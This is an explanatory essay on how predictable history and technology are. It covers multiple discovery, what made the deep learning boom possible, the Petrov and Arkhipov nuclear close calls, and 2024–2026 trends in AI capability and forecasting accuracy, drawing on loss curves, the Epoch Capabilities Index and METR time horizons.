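Barnett and colleagues also compare whole societies. The peoples of Spain and Mexico had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Yet both had irrigation, currency, street grids around central plazas, tax officials, professional armies, and a monarch who ruled over hereditary nobles.

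This is close to a natural experiment, but it has only two runs. Spain hadn't invented most of these things independently. The number zero, for instance, reached it from India through the Arab world. So the comparison is between the Americas and the whole connected Old World. The two had developed similar institutions, but they were thousands of years apart on some important technologies, and those gaps helped the Spanish win. The Aztecs had no ocean-going ships, iron tools or carts, although people in Mexico had made small wheeled figures centuries earlier. People in the Old World had been smelting iron for more than 2,500 years by the time the Spanish arrived.

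The same invention can also have very different effects. Chinese printers used movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters, which made it much less useful to them than to European printers with an alphabet.

*Water Above the Ocean*, Keller's reply to Barnett and colleagues, agrees that technology largely shapes society but argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is fixed. In Keller's view, Britain was always going to lose the United States, Canada and India. The United States broke away quickly, Canada took over power gradually, and India's independence left hundreds of thousands dead and millions displaced. Describing all three outcomes simply as independence leaves out most of what people care about.

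### What lists of multiple discoveries leave out

People who collect examples of multiple discovery don't usually count the discoveries that only one person made, so a list of 260 cases shows that multiple discovery happens but not how often. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that account for both kinds, and found much lower rates than the famous examples suggest.

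In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If people are on average halfway through a project, the chance of being beaten to a result over a whole project is about 2.5%. The rate is similar in structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly all their protein models in one database. The rate for patents is far lower. Until 2013, the US patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention, and it decided only 1,329 of these cases over a period in which inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications.

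Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, took a different approach in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* He started with about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 in a Wikipedia timeline and checked whether anyone else had worked on each one. The rates differ enormously:

| What researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| US patent applications, about 1996–2012 | 0.02% |
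| Scientific projects, 1966 | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Major inventions with several successes or near-successes, 1800–1970 | 38% |
| Major inventions with any similar effort, including plausible designs nobody built | 55% |

The most likely explanation is that important problems attract more people. Proteins that looked important before anyone knew their structure attracted many more research teams. Papers on proteins with several discoverers later received an average of 26 citations, compared with 17 for papers on the others. Potter's figures may still be somewhat high, because historians search harder for forgotten rivals of famous inventors and it is often unclear whether two inventors worked independently.

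A much larger study reaches a stronger conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) searched over 40 million journal articles for influential papers that later researchers cited in place of an earlier paper. They counted papers that replaced the same earlier one as multiple discoveries. They found that breakthroughs come in groups and concluded that they are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. But two papers can replace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, so the measure may show only that good problems lead to several good papers.

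### How long the world would have waited

Clancy also uses the rates of multiple discovery to estimate roughly how long it would take someone else to make a discovery. Suppose a scientist drops a project, and each year there is a 2% or 3% chance that someone else completes it. The chance that the project is still incomplete after 20 years is 0.98²⁰ or 0.97²⁰, which is 67% or 54%. If the idea is important and the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that it is still incomplete after 20 years falls to 12%, and there is about an even chance that someone completes it within seven years.

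Without their original creators, most papers and patents might not have appeared for decades, but someone else would usually have produced the important ones sooner. Clancy expects the worst gaps among ideas whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people are working on them.

Wars provide a direct test of what happens when scientists can't follow each other's work. After the First World War began, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Paper titles show that the two sides worked on increasingly different subjects until the war ended, and didn't fully converge again afterwards. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had largely neglected. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been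 unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

In a later essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks what would happen if the history of technology ran again. He expects strong path dependence. Most technologies combine earlier ones, and people explore only a few of the enormous number of possible combinations, often for accidental reasons. Technologies that get an early lead then attract more money and effort. But perhaps only a small fraction of the combinations are useful. People can also look ahead, which biological evolution can't, and they can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes. Clancy concludes that the timing, order and details of technologies could differ a great deal, but that the major paradigms would probably appear eventually.

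Saying that an invention would eventually have appeared leaves open whether the wait would have been five years or five hundred. Potter tried to narrow this down by asking the AI model Claude when each of a list of major inventions first became possible. He reported the results in *How Long Do We Wait for New Inventions?*, much of which is reprinted in (Roughly) Daily. By Claude's estimates, more than half of the 166 inventions it dated were made within ten years of becoming straightforward to make. But for 30 of them, inventors could plausibly have succeeded more than a century earlier. The delays became shorter over time, and all 60 inventions after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward.

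Claude, an AI model, estimated these dates but already had information on when each invention actually appeared, which may have biased its estimates towards the actual dates. The list also leaves out useful inventions that nobody has made yet, which have been delayed the longest. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) also argues that most inventions couldn't have come much earlier, but gives randomised clinical trials as an exception.

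### Deep learning and the chips it needed

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, credits the boom to three people who persisted with unpopular projects.

Geoffrey Hinton helped popularise an efficient way to train neural networks in 1986 and kept working on them after they went out of fashion. In 2006 Nvidia, the chip company headed by Jensen Huang, announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use graphics chips for other kinds of computing. Investors disliked the expense, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%.

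The third was Fei-Fei Li, who began work in 2007 on ImageNet, a collection that grew to 14 million labelled pictures. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far. She calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to label the images, then found that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, could cut that to two years. In the first two years of the contest she organised around ImageNet, the winning programs used an older method and improved only slightly.

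In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics chips. Its five guesses included the correct label for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner. AlexNet's design differed little from that of the networks Yann LeCun built in the 1990s to read handwriting, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 60,000.

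In a 2020 essay, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, coined the term "hardware lottery" for the way a method can succeed because it suits the available chips, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks did poorly for two decades because ordinary processors perform calculations largely one after another. They then succeeded because graphics chips perform many calculations at once, a feature that engineers had developed for video games.

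To estimate how much later deep learning could have taken off, we can ask what would have replaced each of the three ingredients:

| What is missing | Nearest substitutes | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | A Swiss group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics chips | One or two years |
| ImageNet | Other image collections, and the same cheap online labour for anyone who wanted a bigger one | One to four years |
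| CUDA | Rival makers' graphics chips, harder ways of programming them, and large clusters of ordinary processors, which Google used for a big neural network in 2012 | Two to five years |

These delays are guesses, and they wouldn't simply add up, because a breakthrough with one ingredient would have encouraged people to supply the others. Deep learning could also have taken off a little earlier, but Mechanical Turk and CUDA only appeared in the mid-2000s, and a collection like ImageNet would have been hugely expensive before then. If these guesses are about right, deep learning could have taken off at any time between about 2009 and 2018. It helped that the ingredients didn't depend on anyone believing in neural networks, since gamers paid for the chips and Li wanted a better test for computer vision.

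A shift of several years could still change a great deal, including which companies and governments could benefit. Huang's decision to keep funding CUDA probably mattered far more to Nvidia's fortunes than to whether anyone trained large neural networks. After AlexNet, Nvidia's chips became the industry standard.

Barnett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's GPT-4 as evidence that inventions follow quickly once their ingredients exist. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But Nvidia was selling so many powerful chips by 2020 partly because of demand for AI. If deep learning had taken off five years later, the ingredients for GPT-4 would probably have arrived later too.

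The hardware lottery may have affected which method AI researchers adopted more than when AI advanced. Chipmakers now design chips for the calculations that neural networks need, so an approach that requires different chips has to be good enough to justify the cost of developing them. This resembles Arthur's market, in which each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next buyer. We don't know whether AI research has locked in to a worse method, because nobody has spent comparable sums on the alternatives.

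### Petrov and Arkhipov

Close calls with nuclear weapons are the most famous cases of one person's decision changing history. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the early-warning centre, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. In the popular account, Petrov defied orders and saved the world, because reporting an attack would have led to a nuclear strike.

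Specialists disagree about how close Petrov's false alarm came to causing a nuclear launch. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors could have checked a warning against ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would have waited for more confirmation before launching. But the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. U.S.-Soviet relations were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

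The story of Vasily Arkhipov is harder to verify. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the torpedo could be fired, two voted in favour, and Arkhipov refused.

That version goes back largely to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, whose recollections appeared about forty years later. In his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. Orlov didn't describe a formal vote. Svetlana Savranskaya, a historian at the National Security Archive, has noted that other Soviet submariners dispute parts of his account. In a 1997 talk,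 Arkhipov described a different danger, which came after B-59 surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine and fired near it, and he thought a captain could easily have taken this for an attack and responded.

Both incidents were probably dangerous, and in both a level-headed officer seems to have made war less likely, though we don't know by how much. If a warning from Petrov would have had a 2% chance of leading to war, his judgement mattered enormously, even though peace would still have been the most likely outcome had he judged differently.

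### Why survivors can't read off the odds

The risk of accidental nuclear war depends on how often alarms occur and how often an alarm leads to war. Historians can try to count the alarms, although governments keep some secret and storytellers exaggerate others. They have much less evidence for estimating the second rate, because no alarm has led to a nuclear war.

Suppose there have been ten serious alarms. The chance of getting through all ten without a war would be about 90% if each had a 1% chance of causing one, and about 60% if each had a 5% chance. The peaceful record fits both figures fairly well, even though the overall risk of war is about 10% in the first case and 40% in the second. Even a 26% risk per alarm would leave about a 5% chance of avoiding war in all ten. A long list of near misses therefore can't show by itself whether the world has been very lucky, as some people believe,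 or the safeguards work, as others do.

Close calls are also harder to interpret when nobody would have survived the disaster. If each alarm carried a 1% risk of extinction in a thousand worlds and a 30% risk in another thousand, about 904 of the safer worlds and 28 of the more dangerous ones would remain after ten alarms. Historians in all the remaining worlds would find the same record of ten alarms and no disaster. If they assumed that both kinds of world were equally common at the start, they could conclude that theirs was probably one of the safer ones. But some philosophers doubt that people can treat their own survival as evidence in this way, since they could never have observed the alternative. This problem is smaller for nuclear war than for human extinction, because a nuclear war would probably have left survivors.

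We can learn more by studying the separate steps that lead to a disaster. Warning systems give many false alarms, so engineers can measure how often satellites report missiles that aren't there and how often radar fails to correct the mistake. Multiplying these rates gives a risk estimate that doesn't depend on our having survived. The estimate will be too low if the safeguards tend to fail together, as they might in a crisis, when frightened commanders expect an attack and have only minutes to decide.

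## Trends in AI capability and the record of forecasting them

Of all the features of AI development, the general level of capability is the most likely to be predictable in the way climate is, even if individual events are not. Thousands of researchers at competing companies contribute to it, so one person's luck should have little effect on the total. If the comparison with climate holds, a forecaster should be able to extend the capability trend without knowing which company will release which model.

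### Loss, the capabilities index and the time horizon

To calculate pretraining loss, researchers run a model on a sample of text. At each point the model gives some probability p to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. A model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would have a loss of about 0.99, and one that gave it 47% would have about 0.76. Those are the levels of GPT-3.5 and of OpenAI's best released model in late 2026, according to figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do.

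In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is the key to understanding progress. He thinks most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many tests into one score. A single test is a poor basis for a long trend, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a similar index of mathematics tests. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

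1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. If a is 1 and b is 0, abilities of 0, 1 and 2 give success rates of 50%, 73% and 88%. The ECI's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

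METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it works like this:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long the successful attempts took.
2. A model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took people.
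4. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, though this doesn't mean that it could work alone for that long. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it did not have an even chance on every two-hour task.

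These are the latest values:

| Measure | Latest value | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model | Falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026 |
| ECI | 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | About 14 points a year since September 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | Beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026 | Doubling about every four months |

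The ECI figures come from Epoch's updates of September and November 2026. The loss figures for the newest models come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

### How much the measurements can bear

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

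Such errors don't change the growth rate, because they apply to every model. If all the horizons are 2.3 times too long, the line on the graph is too high but equally steep. The errors do affect forecasts of when AI will manage month-long tasks. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the date by about five months if horizons double every four months.

Equal increases in the time a task takes people may not be equal increases in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for those systems as tasks that take thirty. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model will seem to improve suddenly as its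 horizon crosses that first range. This might explain a burst of fast growth at short horizons, but leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025 and their horizons have kept growing quickly.

The ECI has a similar weakness. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The post also warns that the ECI and the time horizon may share measurement errors, so a speedup in one only weakly confirms a speedup in the other.

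All these measures also favour work that a computer can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that matter for AI research. Its new tasks included some that require judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. So we should read the trends below as trends in programming, mathematics and similar work, and expect slower growth in some other abilities.

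### The acceleration of 2024

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth may have sped up in 2024. Newsroom America now gives a doubling time of four months, which raises the horizon's growth over a year from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 8.

The ECI began rising faster at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. If it now rises by 14 points a year, it rose by about 7 points a year in that earlier period. Epoch AI also estimates that the time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024.

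To check whether the acceleration was real, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and scored each curve's predictions for the next six months, then repeated the test with later dates. On three of four measures, two straight lines gave the best forecasts, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

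The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well in Epoch's test as the two straight lines. The eight candidates included an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Curves that give nearly the same predictions for six months can give very different ones for ten years, as Kurzweil and Modis found with their exponentials and S-curves.

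The break also began at one company. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, only OpenAI's models started improving faster that year. They then overtook the others, so OpenAI's trend became the frontier's trend. Anthropic's models didn't start improving faster until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

The argument that luck averages out across thousands of researchers is weaker for the frontier, which is the best score at any time rather than an average. One company that finds a better method can change the frontier's slope. But when another company adopts the same method a year later, the discovery looks more like the aluminium smelting process, which Hall and Héroult each discovered independently in 1886, than a lucky accident. On that reading, chance shifted the timing of the change in slope by perhaps a year or so, but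 had much less influence on whether it happened.

### Nine months of OpenAI's loss

The trend in pretraining loss broke more sharply in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

We can work out what this would have done to a forecast. Nine months is three quarters of a year, so a person who extended the old trend from February to November 2026 would have predicted a fall of

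0.022 × 0.75 ≈ 0.017

while the new trend gives

0.156 × 0.75 ≈ 0.117.

The forecast would have been too small by 0.1. At the old rate, a fall of 0.117 would have taken more than five years.

Differences in random seeds between training runs can't explain this, because they hardly affect average scores. Scaling laws, which researchers use to relate computing power to loss, also predict the opposite. Under these laws, multiplying computing power by a given factor always cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same percentage, so steady growth in computing power should make loss fall more and more slowly. For example, if the reducible part starts at 0.5 and shrinks by 10% a year, it falls by 0.05 in the first year, 0.045 in the second and about 0.04 in the third.

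The size of the break is less certain than its existence. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR puts the new rate at between four and ten times the old one, depending on how it fits the trend. OpenAI measured the losses on a sample of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, which could distort comparisons between those models but is too early to have caused a break in 2026.

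### The curve that Anthropic published

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's losses. The two companies used different data, so nobody can compare the levels, but we can compare the shapes. 机器之心 also gives each model's score on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

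| Model | Date | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
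| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 (release date) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's curve has no break as sharp as OpenAI's. Its first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Mythos Preview had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, so loss fell by about 0.020 a year. It fell by another 0.013 from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the rate over that period was about 0.022 a year, hardly any faster than before. 机器之心 dates the model to September, which would make the rate about 0.031 a year. Ending with the unreleased model instead gives a rate of about 0.043 a year since April, roughly double the earlier rate, but this exaggerates the change because the earlier points are all released models, and companies finish training models some time before they release them.

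METR also finds that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

The table also shows why a forecaster can't rely on loss alone. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored more than 15 points higher because of reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

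### Delayed work, or a lasting change

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's break is that several years of work produced results at the same time. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By then the company also had far more computing power than its last successful pretraining run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to be sure of this explanation but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

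The earlier data fit this well. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and GPT-4 a year later, then by only about 0.01 over the next two years. The old trend of 0.022 a year was therefore the average of a large drop and two years of little change. A forecaster who looked at the individual models should have trusted it less than the straight line alone would justify.

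Loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, a period that includes both the standstill and the surge. If gw is right, that average may be a better guide to the next few years than either of METR's two slopes. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at METR's new rate, in autumn 2027 at 0.04 a year, and in spring 2028 at METR's old rate.

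A one-off catch-up at OpenAI wouldn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling slightly faster. A shared cause, such as AI systems that help with research, may have contributed. But most of the difference between the two curves seems specific to OpenAI. Its loss has been trajectory-like in this respect, because predicting the break would have required knowing when the company would fix its pretraining problems.

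The ECI shows no matching break in early 2026. METR researchers suggested why in a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's test scores depend on how well it predicts text and how well it uses a long answer to reason through a problem. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's models improved mainly in reasoning, while their loss (their error in predicting text) stayed flat. In 2026 their loss fell quickly. As the main source of progress changed, overall scores kept rising at a similar rate.

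If this is right, the ECI is more predictable than the individual methods behind it, much as climate is more predictable than weather. When one method stalls, companies put their effort into another, and the ECI keeps rising at about the same rate. But METR offers this as a hypothesis, and the same switch to reasoning nearly doubled the ECI's growth in 2024, so switching methods can sustain growth while changing its rate.

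### What drives the trend

The obvious candidates for the forcing in AI are computing power, money, researchers and, increasingly, AI systems that do research themselves.

The computing power used to train leading models has grown fairly steadily, rising three- to fourfold a year for much of the past decade. It is predictable a year or two ahead because companies have to order chips and build data centres before they can use them. For example, the forum comment *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that the growth would last into 2026, when companies would finish campuses that draw a gigawatt of power.

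Over longer periods, money becomes the limit. A cost of $1 billion that triples every year reaches $243 billion after five years. Cheaper chips slow the increase, but spending can't keep growing at such a rate for long, so a forecaster who expects the trend to continue into the 2030s has to assume that something other than spending will drive it.

Training compute also predicts capability less well than it used to. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan says that better algorithms have become the main source of progress. Companies still need enormous amounts of computing power, but they use much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

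The same comment about time horizons suggests that scaling up reinforcement learning caused the acceleration of 2024. Companies had been using little computing power for it, so they could increase the amount very quickly, but only until it was comparable to the amount they used for pretraining. This would have produced a one-time gain that moved the trend forward by less than a year. If so, growth should have slowed again by now. It hasn't, although another cause may have begun to drive growth just as the effect of scaling up reinforcement learning ended.

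That new cause may be AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal company data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

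Others read the public part of the evidence differently. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks Anthropic's index may have jumped once with the larger Mythos models and then risen about 1.6 times as fast as before. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't just be the gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI already had in 2024. If Anthropic has caught up with a method that OpenAI found earlier, its progress in 2027 should settle at the new rate, but if research done by AI is causing the increase, the rate should keep rising as the models improve.

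Investment in computing drives AI capability roughly from the outside, as carbon dioxide drives warming. AI research also drives capability, but is itself affected by it. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

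Suppose that AI does all the research, that each doubling of its capability doubles the amount of research it does per month, and that each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last. If one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the one after that 6.75, and so on. Any number of doublings takes less than 48 months in total. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much research as the last, the doublings take 12, 15 and then 18.75 months, and progress slows down.

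So the long-run forecast depends on whether one number is above or below 2, just as a tiny change in k decided the outcome in Lorenz-style systems. Some other limit would stop the accelerating case from running to infinity, and Davidson's main candidate is the computing power needed for experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, so he rejects the most extreme version of this limit, in which extra research labour barely helps without more computing power. But he still thinks compute might cap progress at several times today's pace, and he doesn't regard runaway acceleration as inevitable.

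Companies may also deliberately reduce the forcing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If all frontier developers paused for six weeks, the ECI would fall only about 1.6 points behind its current trend. An agreement between companies could have a much larger effect. Pachocki proposes that they set limits based partly on loss and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

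Such limits would also make loss harder to forecast. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a company could make its loss look worse without harming its products, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining. Loss has followed regular laws partly because researchers were trying to reduce it, so forecasters couldn't rely on those laws once companies had a reason to keep their published loss high.

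### How simple extrapolation has done

We can extend earlier trends to 2026 and score the resulting simple forecasts. The first row of the table uses record ECI scores from September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-preview reached 135, to November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.

| What the forecaster predicts | Trend used | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score in November 2026 | The 14 months to November 2025 | 170 | 174 |
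| Best ECI score in November 2026 | The slower trend before April 2024 | 146 | 174 |
| Time horizon in April 2026 | Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes | 6 hours | Probably close to or above 16 hours |
| Fall in OpenAI's loss, February to November 2026 | 2022 to early 2026 | 0.017 | 0.117 |

The time horizon result is an inference. METR added its warning about values above 16 hours on the day it added Mythos Preview, which suggests that the model scored in that range. Epoch revises old ECI scores as it adds tests, so a difference of a few points between versions means little.

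The forecast from recent ECI data was off by about three months of progress, which is impressive for a year in which reasoning, pretraining and AI research all changed. But the forecast from before April 2024 was off by 28 points, or two years of progress at the current rate. Extrapolating the trends worked well until their slopes changed. All four forecasts were too low, but the errors aren't independent, because the shift to reasoning models affected several of them.

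### How forecasters have done

The 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor cited also asked about near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran it, later scored the questions that had come due by mid-2025. The participants included experts on AI and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. These are the average probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

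| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9% | 21% |
| Best score on MMLU, a broad exam | 7% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2% | 9% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They did worst on the Olympiad, which is the closest of the four to a single event. This is only weak evidence that aggregates are easier to predict, because a test score is an aggregate over hundreds of questions, and the forecasters still gave little chance to scores as high as those the models reached. The numbers also depend on how the organisers defined each outcome, so the gap between 2% and 7% may mean nothing.

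Forecasters in an earlier contest had also underestimated progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI test scores as of June 2022. Their median forecast for MATH was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. For MMLU they predicted 57%, and the result was about 68%. They came much closer on two computer vision tests, where scores did not jump as much.

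Organisers tend to ask forecasters about well-known tests. Companies work on a test once it becomes well known, so its scores can rise faster than AI's general usefulness. This made the problem harder for these forecasters than for most and may excuse some of their error, but a good forecaster should have allowed for it.

The best-known forecast that was too fast is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025. When the group graded its own predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on track. Descriptive predictions, such as those about how companies will use AI agents, give the grader more room to call them correct, so their better record doesn't necessarily contradict the climate reply.

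By November 2026 the comparison had reversed, and Mowshowitz judged that the doubling of progress in METR's assessment put the world several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is one writer's informal comparison of one measure, and a full grading of 2026 could look different. Still, a reasonable scenario can evidently be too fast one year and too slow the next.

Forecasts made for 2026 seem mostly to have been too low again. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR's estimate of a factor of 2 covers all causes, but if AI caused most of the increase, AI alone probably sped up progress by a factor of about 1.5 or more. The bottom of METR's range would still fit Greenblatt's forecast, so he may turn out to have been nearly right.

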